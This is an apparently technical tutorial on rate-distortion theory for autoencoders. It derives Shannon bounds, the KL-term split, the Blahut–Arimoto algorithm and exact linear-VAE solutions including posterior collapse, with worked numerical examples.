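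The floor depends on the decoder having no other input. Suppose the decoder also has a related value, such as the same pixel in the previous video frame. If the source and the related value are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, then σ²(1 − ρ²) replaces σ² in the formula. With ρ = 0.9 and σ² = 1, the floor at 1 bit drops from 0.25 to 0.0475. The floor is the same whether or not the encoder can see the related value. *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems* (Gastpar and Sula, 2024) surveys this case.

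### Tokens and noisy latents

Some autoencoders have a discrete code of N tokens, each an index into a codebook of K entries. The code can take K^N different values, so it carries at most N log₂ K bits. For example, suppose a data item consists of 64 independent Gaussian values with variance 1, and the code has 16 tokens from a codebook of 256 entries. The code carries at most 128 bits, or 2 bits per value, so the mean squared error per value is at least 0.0625. If the trained encoder uses only 64 of the 256 entries, the limit falls to 96 bits and the minimum error rises to 0.125.

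A continuous latent has a limit if noise is added to it. Suppose one latent dimension is a signal of variance P plus independent Gaussian noise of variance N. Given X, only the noise is uncertain, so the information is h(Z) − h(noise). The variance of Z is P + N, and a Gaussian has the largest entropy for that variance, so the latent carries at most

½ log(1 + P/N).

A signal-to-noise ratio of 15 allows 2 bits per dimension, and k dimensions allow k times as much. Without the limit on P, an encoder could scale up its signal until the noise was negligible. In a VAE, the m² in the KL term penalizes large signals.

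One noisy latent can reach the floor for one Gaussian value without block coding, because scaling before and after the noise reproduces the Gaussian test channel. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, this leaves an error of σ²/16, which is the floor at 2 bits. Two latents with a ratio of 3 each also carry 2 bits in total, but sending the same value through both leaves an error of σ²/7. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation* (2016) proves that a compressor followed by an error-correcting code closes such gaps when the blocks are long. It also warns that these two-stage systems can be unstable, because they do not degrade gradually when the noise is stronger than planned.

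### Rate is not dimension

Without noise or rounding, the number of latent dimensions does not limit an autoencoder's rate, although it is often used as a measure of compression. A single real number has infinitely many digits, so it can hold any number of other values. To store 0.314 and 0.592 in one number, alternate their digits to get 0.351942. A decoder can undo this with zero error. On a computer, a 32-bit number holds at most 32 bits of information, but for the three-component Gaussian with variances (8, 2, 0.25), that would still permit a total error of about two millionths. A network is unlikely to learn to interleave digits, because the map jumps wherever a digit changes, but the rate-distortion function does not rule it out.

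When the decoder is linear, the number of latent dimensions does limit how small the error can be. With k latent dimensions, every reconstruction lies in a subspace of at most k dimensions, so the error is at least the average squared distance from the data to that subspace. The best subspace is spanned by the k directions of largest variance, which principal component analysis finds, and the minimum error is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. For variances (8, 2, 0.25), this minimum is 2.25 with one dimension and 0.25 with two, no matter how many bits the code carries.

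The two limits can also apply together. The table gives the least total error when the decoder is linear and the code has a limited rate, with reverse water-filling over the retained directions only:

| Latent dimensions | 1 bit | 3 bits | 5.5 bits | No limit on bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 2.375 | 2.254 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 0.427 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 0.375 | 0 |

At 1 bit, adding dimensions does not reduce the error. At 3 bits, a second dimension nearly halves it, but a third does not help because its variance is below the water level. In the first row, the error barely falls beyond 3 bits because nearly all of it comes from the two missing directions.

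Different bottlenecks can leave the same error. A single noiseless linear dimension leaves an error of 2.25, all of it in the two smaller components. A 2-bit code also has a minimum error of 2.25, but it uses 1.5 bits for the largest component and 0.5 for the second, and leaves some error in all three. A code needs 6.4 bits to match the error of two noiseless linear dimensions.

### The Gaussian is the hardest source

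For non-Gaussian data, the error can fall below the value given by applying reverse water-filling to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, though people often treat that value as a lower bound. For example, a fair coin with values +1 and −1 has variance 1, so the Gaussian formula gives an error of 0.25 at 1 bit, but 1 bit is enough to send the coin's value with no error.

For non-Gaussian data the formula is an upper bound on R(D). To see why, take any source with mean zero and variance σ², and pass it through the Gaussian test channel, X̂ = aX + W, with a = 1 − D/σ² and W a Gaussian of variance aD. The squared error depends only on variances, so it is still D. The mutual information is h(X̂) − h(W). The variance of X̂ is aσ², and no distribution with that variance has more entropy than a Gaussian, so

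I(X;X̂) ≤ ½ log(2πe · aσ²) − ½ log(2πe · aD) = ½ log(σ²/D).

This map achieves an error of D at no more than the Gaussian rate, and the best map for the source may need a lower one. The argument also works for vectors, with one such channel for each eigenvector whose eigenvalue is above the water level, because the Gaussian also has the largest entropy for a given covariance matrix. So among all sources with the same covariance, the Gaussian needs the most bits at every distortion.

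### The Shannon lower bound

A floor for non-Gaussian data has to use the source's own entropy, which the first half of the Gaussian proof already allows. The result is the *Shannon lower bound*:

R(D) ≥ h(X) − ½ log(2πeD).

It looks more like the Gaussian formula in terms of the *entropy power* N(X), which is the variance of a Gaussian with the same differential entropy as X. Then, as long as D is at most N(X),

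½ log(N(X)/D) ≤ R(D) ≤ ½ log(σ²/D).

A bottleneck of C bits therefore has an error of at least N(X) · 2^(−2C). For a Gaussian, N(X) equals σ², so the two bounds coincide. For any other source, the gap between them in rate is the KL divergence of the source from a Gaussian with the same variance, which equals the difference between their entropies. Gastpar and Sula conclude that the Gaussian is the hardest source to compress for a given variance and the easiest for a given entropy.

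Take the Laplace distribution with variance 1, whose density is

p(x) = (1/√2) exp(−√2 |x|).

A Laplace source with unit variance has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. The formula in the slides from Linköping University gives it a differential entropy of ½ log₂(2e²) = 1.943 bits, compared with 2.047 for the Gaussian. The difference is ½ log₂(π/e) = 0.104 bits, and the entropy power is e/π = 0.865. At D = 0.25, the rate is therefore between 0.896 and 1 bit per value. At 1 bit per value, no autoencoder can have a mean squared error below 0.216, and codes over long blocks can reach 0.25 or less.

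For the Laplace source, R(D) is always above its lower bound. Equality would require X to be the sum of a reconstruction and independent Gaussian noise, which is impossible because such a sum has a smooth density and the Laplace density has a corner at zero. But the bound becomes very accurate as D gets small. Adding Gaussian noise of variance D to X gives a rate that exceeds the lower bound by h(X + noise) − h(X), which is at most D nats for this source. So at D = 0.01, R(D) is between 3.218 and 3.232 bits, while the Gaussian formula gives 3.322.

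Kostina's *Data compression with low distortion and finite blocklength* (2015) reaches the same conclusion for continuous sources in general, which rarely attain the bound but often come close to it at low distortion. Koch's *The Shannon Lower Bound is Asymptotically Tight* (2015) gives the condition for this. For a source with a density and finite differential entropy, the gap vanishes as D goes to zero if the data has finite entropy after being rounded down to whole numbers. If that entropy is infinite, as it is for some extremely heavy-tailed sources, R(D) is infinite at every D.

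### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The gap of 0.104 bits is small because the Laplace distribution resembles a Gaussian, but data that lie on a curve or surface inside a larger space do not resemble one. For example, points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 in the plane have uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance ½, so the Gaussian formula gives a rate of log₂(1/D), where D is the total error. At 8 bits, the supposed minimum error is 0.0039.

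A very simple code divides the circle into 256 equal arcs, sends the number of the arc containing the point, and reconstructs the point at the average position of that arc. This also takes 8 bits, but the error is about 0.00005, 78 times smaller than the Gaussian formula gives. Another bit halves the length of each arc and so divides the error by 4, whereas the Gaussian formula splits the bit between two dimensions and so only divides the error by 2. The ratio between the two errors therefore doubles with every bit, and at 16 bits it is about 20,000.

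A perfect circle has no density in the plane, so its differential entropy is minus infinity and the Shannon lower bound is useless. Real data usually have some thickness. If the radius varies with a standard deviation of 0.01, the upper and lower bounds differ by about 5 bits, and each halving of the thickness widens the gap by another bit. The true rate can lie well inside that range. At a total error of 0.0033, the lower bound is 3.2 bits and the Gaussian upper bound is 8.2 bits, but dividing the circle into 32 arcs achieves this error with 5 bits.

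Koliander, Pichler and colleagues repaired the lower bound for such cases by defining an entropy for data on a lower-dimensional surface (*Entropy and Source Coding for Integer-Dimensional Singular Random Variables*, 2015). At small errors, the rate grows roughly as (d/2) log(1/D), where d is the *rate-distortion dimension*. This dimension is 1 for the circle and 2 for a Gaussian in the plane. It need not be a whole number, and for certain self-similar distributions it equals the fractal dimension (*Lossy Compression of General Random Variables*, 2021).

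Buchanan and colleagues base their textbook on the premise that real data, such as images, have low-dimensional structure in a high-dimensional space. If so, the Gaussian formula applied to the covariance of photographs could be far above their true rate-distortion function, and a network that achieves a lower rate than the formula at the same distortion would not contradict any theorem. Yang and Mandt found that the tightness of their numerical lower bounds depended on the data's intrinsic dimension rather than the number of coordinates.

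### Long blocks and large codebooks

The floor applies to the expected error on new draws from the source, and the error on a training set can fall below it. A training set of 50,000 items is a source with 50,000 outcomes, so 16 bits are enough to identify any item. A decoder that had memorised the set could reproduce every item exactly from a 16-bit code, even if the items were drawn from a Gaussian.

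An autoencoder may not be able to reach the floor, since most autoencoders use one-shot coding. For the variances (8, 2, 0.25) again, with a single token from 8 entries (3 bits), the floor is 1.25. A natural one-shot code uses four levels for the largest component and two for the second, and its error is 8 × 0.1175 + 2 × 0.363 + 0.25 = 1.92.

This penalty matters less for large items. *Approaching Rate-Distortion Limits in Neural Compression with Lattice Transform Coding* (Lei, Hassani and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2024) cites a general result that the best one-shot code needs at most log₂(R + 1) + 5 bits more than the rate-distortion function R. For an image patch of 256 × 256 pixels at 1 bit per pixel, that is at most 21 bits on top of 65,536. For the three-component source at 3 bits, the bound is 7 extra bits, more than twice the rate.

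The result describes the best possible code and ignores the computation needed to find or run it. An unstructured codebook for the image patch would need about 2^65,536 entries. A code made of many tokens avoids storing such a list, since 16 tokens, each chosen from 256 entries, select among 2^128 reconstructions, which the decoder computes as needed. But the decoder network limits which reconstructions are possible, and the encoder has to find a good one without comparing them all.

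## The training loss of a variational autoencoder as rate plus distortion

Shannon's limit applies to every autoencoder, but the training loss of a VAE also contains an estimate of the rate. In the weighted form that is common in the literature, the loss is

E[−ln p(x|z)] + β · E[KL(q(z|x)‖p(z))],

where both averages run over the data and the encoder's noise. The second average is the rate R, and β is its weight. With β = 1 the loss is the negative ELBO. A *β-VAE* is the same model with a weight that the user chooses.

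The first average is the distortion, which has two meanings in the literature. In the *likelihood reading*, the decoder may be any distribution, and the distortion is its average negative log-likelihood. In the *squared-error reading*, the decoder is a Gaussian with a fixed variance s², so the distortion is the squared error, up to a scale factor and a constant. Papers often give both within a few lines, as *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) does. But the best possible trade-off between rate and distortion is a straight line in the likelihood reading and Shannon's curve in the squared-error reading.

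### What the KL term measures

In both readings the rate is the average KL term, which is usually larger than the mutual information between data and code. Write q(z) for the aggregated posterior, the distribution of codes obtained by encoding the whole source. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm splits the KL term in two:

R = E[ln(q(z|x)/q(z))] + E[ln(q(z)/p(z))] = I(X;Z) + KL(q(z)‖p(z)).

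The KL divergence on the right measures the mismatch between the distribution of the encoder's codes and the prior. Since it cannot be negative, R is at least I(X;Z).

Suppose X is a standard normal value and the encoder outputs z = 2x plus noise of variance 1. The codes have variance 5, while the prior has variance 1. The mutual information between X and z is ½ ln 5 = 0.80 nats, but the KL term averages 2 nats. The other 1.20 nats come from the mismatch between the distribution of the codes and the prior. Dividing every code by √5 removes the mismatch and leaves the mutual information unchanged.

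Correlation between latent dimensions has a similar effect. If an encoder sends one Gaussian value through two latents, each with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the KL terms add up to 1 bit. But the latents partly repeat each other, so together they carry only 0.79 bits about the value. The remaining 0.21 bits are mismatch, because the dimensions are independent under the prior.

Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, measured both parts of the KL term on the MNIST training set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. For a VAE with two latent dimensions, the average KL term was 7.41 nats, of which 7.20 were information and 0.21 mismatch. With ten dimensions it was 19.17 nats, of which 10.82 were information and 8.35 mismatch. They concluded that better priors would improve VAEs more than better encoders would.

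That conclusion may be too strong, because their mutual information measures only what the code reveals about which training image the encoder received, and this cannot exceed ln 60,000 = 11.0 nats. The KL term is 19.17 nats, so at least 8.17 nats must count as mismatch, however good the prior is. If the average ran over the full source instead of the 60,000 images, some of this mismatch could count as information.

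For a given encoder, the best prior is the aggregated posterior, but its density is slow to compute because it is a sum over the whole dataset. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (Brekelmans, Moyer and colleagues, 2019) avoids computing it. The encoder outputs z = f(x) + S(x)ε, as in a VAE, but it builds the noise ε from other encoded data items so that z has the same distribution as ε. The entropies of z and ε then cancel, and the mutual information is the average of −ln|det S(x)|.

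The split also affects how to interpret β. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) treats β as the multiplier for a limit on I(X;Z), but in an ordinary β-VAE, β multiplies the whole KL term, including the mismatch.

### The likelihood reading

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, combined this upper bound on the mutual information with a lower bound. Let H be the entropy of the data, and let D for now be the decoder's average negative log-likelihood. The mutual information is H minus H(X|Z), the uncertainty about x that remains once z is known. If the decoder gave the exact distribution of x given z, D would equal H(X|Z). Any other decoder has a larger D, and the excess is the average KL divergence of its distribution from the exact one. So D is at least H(X|Z), and therefore

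H − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R.

In the earlier example of a fair coin toss X, a report Z that is wrong 11% of the time carries 0.5 bits about X. If the decoder uses an error rate of 1% instead, D is 0.74 bits and H − D is 0.26. If the prior gives a report of heads a probability of 0.75, R rises to 0.71 bits. The value of 0.5 lies between these two bounds, and both would equal it if the decoder and the prior matched the true probabilities.

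Adding the two gaps gives

D + R = H + KL(q(z)‖p(z)) + E[KL(q(x|z)‖p(x|z))],

where q(x|z) is the exact distribution of the data given the code and p(x|z) is the decoder's. D + R is the negative ELBO, so it can never be lower than the entropy of the data.

For discrete data, neither the rate nor the distortion D can be negative. On a plot with the rate on the horizontal axis and D on the vertical axis, every possible model lies on or above the straight line from (0, H) to (H, 0), where H is the entropy of the data. To the right of (H, 0), the boundary follows the horizontal axis, since a model can always use more rate than it needs.

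At one end of the line, (H, 0), the code contains everything, and the decoder reproduces each data item exactly. Alemi and colleagues call this the auto-encoding limit. At the other end, (0, H), which they call the auto-decoding limit, the code contains nothing, but the decoder has learned the whole distribution of the data by itself. Its output for a given item is therefore another draw from the source. A decoder that generates an image one pixel at a time, predicting each from those before it, can come close to this limit.

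Every model on the line D + R = H has the same ELBO, whether it ignores its code or stores everything in it. With very flexible networks, which of these models results depends on the details of training.

Changing β doesn't solve this. On the line, the weighted loss is H − (1 − β)R, so it is lowest at the largest useful rate, H, when β is below 1, and at a rate of zero when β is above 1. No value of β singles out a point in between. Alemi and colleagues suggest setting a target rate and minimising D at that rate, which picks out a single point.

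Real networks can express only some encoders, decoders and priors, so their frontier lies above the line and is usually curved. When it is curved, β can select the point where D falls by β for each extra nat of rate. Alemi and colleagues trained several kinds of VAE and found that the position of this point depends on the architecture.

### Fixing the decoder variance

For a Gaussian decoder with output x̂ and variance s², the negative log-likelihood of a data item with n values is

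−ln p(x|z) = ‖x − x̂‖²/(2s²) + (n/2) ln(2πs²).

If s² is fixed, the second term is a constant. If the model can choose s², the best value is the mean squared error per value. A single standard normal value shows the difference. Suppose the encoder and decoder reach the Gaussian rate-distortion function exactly. The table gives the rate and the negative ELBO in nats:

| Squared error | Rate | Negative ELBO, s² free | Negative ELBO, s² = 0.25 |
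|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.42 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.125 | 1.04 | 1.42 | 1.52 |
| 0.0625 | 1.39 | 1.42 | 1.74 |

When the decoder variance s² is free, every point on Shannon's curve has the same loss, 1.42 nats, which is the differential entropy of the source. The curve is therefore a straight line when the distortion D is measured as negative log-likelihood. For continuous data, D has no lower limit, because a probability density can be arbitrarily large. When s² is fixed at 0.25, the loss has a single minimum, at a squared error of 0.25.

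A fixed variance therefore tells the model how much error to leave, which the ELBO with a free decoder does not.

### One number for β and s²

With D again standing for the expected squared error, summed over the n values, dividing the weighted loss by β gives

R + D/(2βs²) + constant.

This is Shannon's sum of information and weighted error, with R in place of the mutual information. The weight on the error is κ = 1/(2βs²) = 1/(2θ), where θ = βs². In a plot of rate against squared error, models with equal loss lie on a straight line of slope −1/(2θ), and minimizing the loss means finding the lowest such line that the networks can reach. For a Gaussian source, θ is the water level of reverse water-filling.

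So a decoder variance of 1 with β = 0.25 leads to the same trained model as a variance of 0.25 with β = 1. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (Kim and Lee, 2024) shows that the gradients of two such losses differ only by the constant factor β, which a change of learning rate can offset.

The conventions are easy to confuse:

- Many implementations use the plain squared error without the factor ½. This amounts to s² = ½, so θ = β/2. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, give β/2 as the equivalent variance for a decoder of variance 1 as well, but their own equations lead to β.
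- Rybkin and colleagues also found that common implementations average the two terms over their dimensions instead of summing them. This multiplies θ by the number of data values divided by the number of latent dimensions. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels and 128 latents, the factor is 24.
- Some authors put the weight on the distortion. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems*, do so, and a large β in their notation means a high rate.

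Only θ affects training, but the reported likelihood depends separately on s². For a model with a mean squared error of 0.01 per value on images of 3,072 values, the distortion term is about 2,840 nats with s² = 1 and about −2,710 nats with s² = 0.01. According to Kim and Lee, published log-likelihoods for models of similar visual quality range from about minus a million to plus a million, partly for this reason.

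When the model learns s², the term (n/2) ln(2πs²) is no longer constant, and β and s² have separate effects. For one standard normal value, substituting the best s² leaves a loss of ½(1 − β) ln D plus a constant. Minimizing this loss drives the error towards zero if β is below 1 and raises it until the rate is zero if β is above 1. If β = 1, the loss does not depend on D, as in the table.

Learned variances sometimes shrink towards zero and make training unstable. Rybkin and colleagues found that training is stable when all pixels and images share one variance, which they set directly to the current mean squared error. Kim and Lee combine this with a separately chosen β.

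### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

For a source with finitely many outcomes, an older algorithm computes points on R(D) exactly. It bears the names of Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto, who published independent papers in 1972. The idea is to replace the mutual information in Shannon's sum by an average KL divergence from a distribution r(x̂) over reconstructions that can be chosen freely:

E[KL(p(x̂|x)‖r(x̂))] + κ · E[d(x,x̂)].

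By the same split as for the VAE, the KL term exceeds the mutual information by the mismatch between r and the actual distribution of reconstructions. The best r makes the mismatch zero, so minimising over both r and the map p(x̂|x) gives Shannon's minimum. The algorithm minimises over one at a time:

1. Choose κ, and start with an r that gives every reconstruction some probability, such as equal shares.
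2. Keep r fixed and compute the best map, p(x̂|x) = r(x̂) exp(−κ d(x,x̂))/Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each x add up to 1.
3. Keep the map fixed and set r(x̂) to the distribution of reconstructions that it produces, Σ p(x) p(x̂|x).
4. Repeat the two updates until nothing changes. The map's mutual information and expected error then give the point on R(D) where the slope is −κ.

*Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) derives the formula for the map from Lagrange's conditions. The formula takes each reconstruction's share in r and reduces it with an exponential penalty based on that reconstruction's error.

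In this example, a coin lands heads 70% of the time, each wrongly reconstructed toss counts as an error of 1, and κ is set so that exp(−κ) = ¼. The iteration starts with r at 50% heads. The first map then reconstructs each toss correctly with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8, whether it is heads or tails. It produces heads 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time, which becomes the new r. The next two rounds give 69% and 74%, and r settles at 83%. The final map turns more than half of the tails into heads. It gets 20% of tosses wrong at a rate of 0.16 bits per toss, which is R(D) at that distortion.

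Each update lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. The sum is jointly convex in the map and r, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The user specifies κ and learns the distortion only at the end. *A Constrained BA Algorithm for Rate-Distortion and Distortion-Rate Functions* (2023) instead solves for κ in every round, so the user can set the distortion or the rate directly.

The more serious limitation is that the list of possible reconstructions must be chosen before the algorithm starts. *The information bottleneck method* warns that the updates find the best use of a given list but do not improve the list itself. Continuous data require a grid over the space. With 100 levels per value, three values need a million grid points, and a small image needs far more than any computer can store. Yang and Mandt put the practical limit at two or three dimensions.

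### A β-VAE as a gradient version of the algorithm

In a VAE, the encoder q(z|x) corresponds to the noisy map, the prior p(z) to the distribution r, and θ sets the weight κ = 1/(2θ). The decoder has no counterpart in Blahut–Arimoto because it changes the reconstructions, which the algorithm holds fixed. Yang and Mandt therefore describe β-VAE training as a gradient-descent version of Blahut–Arimoto. Training replaces sums over all outcomes with averages over random samples, and exact updates with small simultaneous adjustments to all the networks.

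Writing g(z) for the decoder's output, the exact update of the map is

q(z|x) = p(z) exp(−‖x − g(z)‖²/(2θ))/Z(x).

This is Bayes' rule for a model that draws z from the prior and adds Gaussian noise of variance θ to g(z). With β = 1, it is the distribution p(z|x) that the encoder of a VAE approximates. The statistical and compression derivations therefore give the encoder the same target distribution.

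The original VAE keeps its prior fixed, so it never updates r. Instead, the encoder has to make its codes fit the prior. A flexible decoder can compensate for much of this restriction because it can reshape a normal distribution into many other distributions of reconstructions.

Yang, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) show in *Estimating the Rate-Distortion Function by Wasserstein Gradient Descent* that substituting the exact map into the sum leaves only the average of −ln Z(x) to minimise, which is a negative log-likelihood up to a constant. Finding a point on R(D) under squared error is therefore the same problem as recovering a distribution of clean values from observations with Gaussian noise of variance θ.

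The Shannon lower bound is exact for some non-Gaussian sources. Suppose each data value is a clean value plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.5. For any θ up to 0.5, the bound is exact, and the optimal reconstructions have the distribution of the clean values plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.5 − θ.

### Why every such VAE lies on or above Shannon's curve

Yang and Mandt proved that the rate and squared error of any VAE give a point on or above R(D). Let D be the squared error between the data and the decoder's output, and let R_g(D) be the least information that any encoder could send through this particular decoder g while keeping the error at or below D. Then

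R ≥ I(X;Z) ≥ R_g(D) ≥ R(D).

The first inequality is the split of the KL term. The next holds because R_g(D) is a minimum over all encoders, including the one in use. The last follows from the data processing inequality. The chain of inequalities also shows where a VAE loses efficiency:

- **Prior.** The difference between R and I(X;Z) is the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior, such as the 1.20 nats in the example with variance 5.
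- **Encoder.** The difference between I(X;Z) and R_g(D) arises when the encoder can't express the best map for its decoder. If two distant codes both decode to something close to x, the best encoder splits its probability between them, and a single Gaussian can't do that.
- **Decoder.** The difference between R_g(D) and R(D) depends on which reconstructions the decoder can produce. For the three-component Gaussian with variances (8, 2, 0.25), a linear decoder with one latent dimension needs 3 bits to reach a total error of 2.375, while R(D) at that error is 1.91 bits. If the decoder maps the codes one-to-one onto all possible reconstructions, this difference disappears.

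The proof does not depend on how well the VAE was trained or on whether its decoder variance is learned, as long as D is the squared error of the output and R is the KL term averaged over the source. The same argument works for other error measures. A linear VAE on Gaussian data can make all three differences zero at once.

This theorem bounds an amount of information but does not guarantee a file size. R(D) is a limit for long blocks, and sending a random code in about R bits requires special methods. The theorem also does not cover the distortion in the likelihood interpretation. As Yang and Mandt point out, that distortion depends on the model and involves no compression task. For example, an auto-decoder for standard normal data has a perfect ELBO at zero rate, but if its output is a fresh draw from the source, its mean squared error is 2, twice that of always outputting zero.

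### Origins of the compression view

The interpretation of such losses as code lengths predates the VAE. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed keeping neural networks simple by minimising the number of bits needed to describe their weights. Habibian, van Rozendaal and colleagues explain the VAE loss in these terms in *Video Compression With Rate-Distortion Autoencoders* (2019). To describe a data item exactly, a sender first transmits z with a code based on the prior, then x with a code based on the decoder. The second message takes about −log p(x|z) bits, which is the reconstruction term.

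The first message takes −log p(z) bits, which on average exceeds the KL term by the entropy of the encoder's noise. Bits-back coding can recover this excess. Brendan Frey and Hinton applied such ideas to source coding in 1997. For discrete data, the negative ELBO is an upper bound on the entropy, the limit of lossless compression. Yang and Mandt present their theorem as the lossy counterpart of that result. In lossy compression the sender transmits only z, and the reconstruction term measures the distortion.

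Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the weight β in 2017, as part of the β-VAE, to obtain latents in which each dimension captures a separate property of the data. According to Alemi and colleagues, Higgins's group did not discuss how the trade-off between rate and distortion differs between kinds of model.

Also in 2017, Johannes Ballé, Valero Laparra and Eero Simoncelli, and separately Lucas Theis and colleagues, trained autoencoders for image compression on a weighted sum of rate and distortion. The connection with the VAE is clearest when the encoder adds uniform noise of width 1 to its output in place of rounding. This noise has a density of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the term for the encoder's distribution vanishes from the loss, as *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026) explains. The KL term is then the average of −log p(z),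 the number of bits that a code based on the prior would use for z.

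## A case solved exactly: a linear autoencoder on Gaussian data

A VAE can lose efficiency through its prior, its encoder or its decoder. When the networks are linear and the data are Gaussian, all three inefficiencies vanish at the optimum, and every weight can be derived in a few lines of calculus. The same calculation shows when a latent dimension stops carrying information, a failure known as *posterior collapse*.

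### One Gaussian variable

Let X be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance λ. The encoder multiplies x by a number a and adds Gaussian noise of variance τ², so its output distribution is N(ax, τ²). The decoder outputs bz, and the prior is N(0, 1). The KL term then averages ½(a²λ + τ² − 1 − ln τ²) nats. The expected squared error is (1 − ab)²λ + b²τ², where the first part comes from shrinking x and the second from the encoder's noise. Dividing the loss by β, dropping constants and writing θ for βs² gives

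L = ½(a²λ + τ² − 1 − ln τ²) + [(1 − ab)²λ + b²τ²]/(2θ).

For a given decoder weight b, setting the derivatives with respect to a and τ² to zero gives the best encoder:

a = b/(b² + θ) and τ² = θ/(b² + θ).

Putting these back into L leaves a function of b alone:

L = ½[λ/(b² + θ) + ln(b² + θ) − ln θ].

This is lowest when b² + θ = λ, which is possible only if λ is at least θ. In that case the solution is

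b² = λ − θ, a = b/λ and τ² = θ/λ.

Three checks show that nothing is wasted:

- The codes have variance a²λ + τ² = (λ − θ)/λ + θ/λ = 1. The aggregated posterior therefore equals the prior.
- The squared error is θ²/λ + θ(λ − θ)/λ = θ.
- Since a²λ + τ² = 1, only −½ ln τ² remains of the KL term, and the rate is ½ ln(λ/θ).

The last two lines are the Gaussian rate-distortion function at D = θ. The output, bz, equals (1 − θ/λ)x plus noise of variance θ(1 − θ/λ). This is the Gaussian test channel, with the latent z as an intermediate variable.

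With λ = 8 and θ = 0.5, b is 2.74, a is 0.342 and τ is 0.25. A data value of 4 gives a latent mean of 1.37. If the noise draw is 0.6, the latent is 1.52 and the reconstruction is 4.16. The rate is 2 bits. Changing the signs of both a and b gives the same output distribution, so the two solutions are equally good.

### A latent that switches off

If λ is below θ, then b² + θ is larger than λ for every b, and L grows as b moves away from zero. L is therefore smallest at b = 0, which makes a = 0 and τ² = 1. The encoder then outputs the prior for every x, the KL term is zero, and the decoder always outputs the mean. This is posterior collapse, and it is also what reverse water-filling prescribes for a component below the water level.

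The rate falls to zero smoothly as θ approaches λ, but its slope jumps there from −1/(2λ) to 0.

When λ is above θ, the gradient at the collapsed solution a = b = 0 is still zero, so a network that started exactly there would stay there. But moving b slightly away from zero, with the encoder adjusted to match, lowers the loss by about b²(λ − θ)/(2θ²). Random starting weights are enough to begin this descent, although progress is slow at first because the reduction in loss grows with the square of b.

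### Several components

For a data vector, matrices replace a and b, and the encoder adds independent noise to each latent. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that at the global optimum each active latent corresponds to one principal component of the data. The matching column of the decoder matrix points along that component and has squared length λ_i − s². Their proof is for β = 1, but training depends only on θ, so θ replaces s² for other values of β.

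The encoder's independent noise makes the latents line up with individual components, even though rotating the latents leaves the distribution of generated data unchanged. The ideal encoder noise has covariance θM⁻¹, where M = WᵀW + θI and W is the decoder matrix. For components with variances 8 and 2, and θ = 0.5, M is diagonal in the aligned solution, with entries 8 and 2. After a 45-degree rotation, M has 5 on the diagonal and 3 off it, so the ideal noise is correlated across the two latents. An encoder with independent noise can't produce that correlation, and the loss rises by ½ ln(25/16) = 0.22 nats. An ordinary linear autoencoder minimises only the squared error, so it finds only the subspace that the components span. Two components of equal variance can still mix freely in the VAE.

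Once the latents are aligned, each one solves the one-variable problem by itself. For the variances (8, 2, 0.25) and θ = 0.5, the solution is:

| Variance λ | Decoder weight b | Encoder weight a | Encoder variance τ² | Rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.74 | 0.34 | 0.0625 | 2 bits | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The total rate is 3 bits and the total error is 1.25, the same as reverse water-filling gives at this water level. Adding a hundred latents would change neither total, because they would all collapse. With s² = 1, raising β collapses the latents in order of increasing variance, at β = 0.25, 2 and 8.

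This works only if the decoder adapts. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* includes a 16-latent toy model whose decoder is the identity matrix. The formula τ² = θ/(b² + θ) still applies with b = 1, so under plain squared error every latent gets the same noise, whatever the variances of the data.

### Learning the decoder variance

Suppose now that β = 1 and the model also chooses s². Including the constants, the negative ELBO of the aligned solution is

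½ Σ [ln(2πc_i) + λ_i/c_i], with c_i = b_i² + s².

This is the average negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian model whose variance along component i is c_i. Only c_i matters, and the split between b_i² and s² does not. With three latents, any s² up to 0.25 allows c_i = λ_i for all three components of the example:

| Decoder variance s² | Rate (bits) | Total error | Negative ELBO (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
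| 2 | 1 | 4.25 | 5.55 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 5.05 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.75 | 4.95 |
| 0.125 | 5.5 | 0.375 | 4.95 |
| 0.0625 | 7 | 0.1875 | 4.95 |

The last three models have the same ELBO, but one carries nearly twice as many bits as another. They lie on the straight-line frontier of the likelihood reading, and in this case every quantity is known exactly. The value of s² that training reaches depends on the initialization and on how training proceeds.

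With fewer latents than data dimensions, s² has a single best value, the average variance of the components without a latent. With two latents that is 0.25, and the model is on Shannon's curve at 4 bits. With one latent it is (2 + 0.25)/2 = 1.125, which gives a rate of 1.42 bits and a total error of 3.375. The rate on Shannon's curve at that error is only 1.36 bits, because the component with variance 2 is above the water level and should get some bits. A learned variance therefore puts the model on the curve only if all the discarded components have equal variance.

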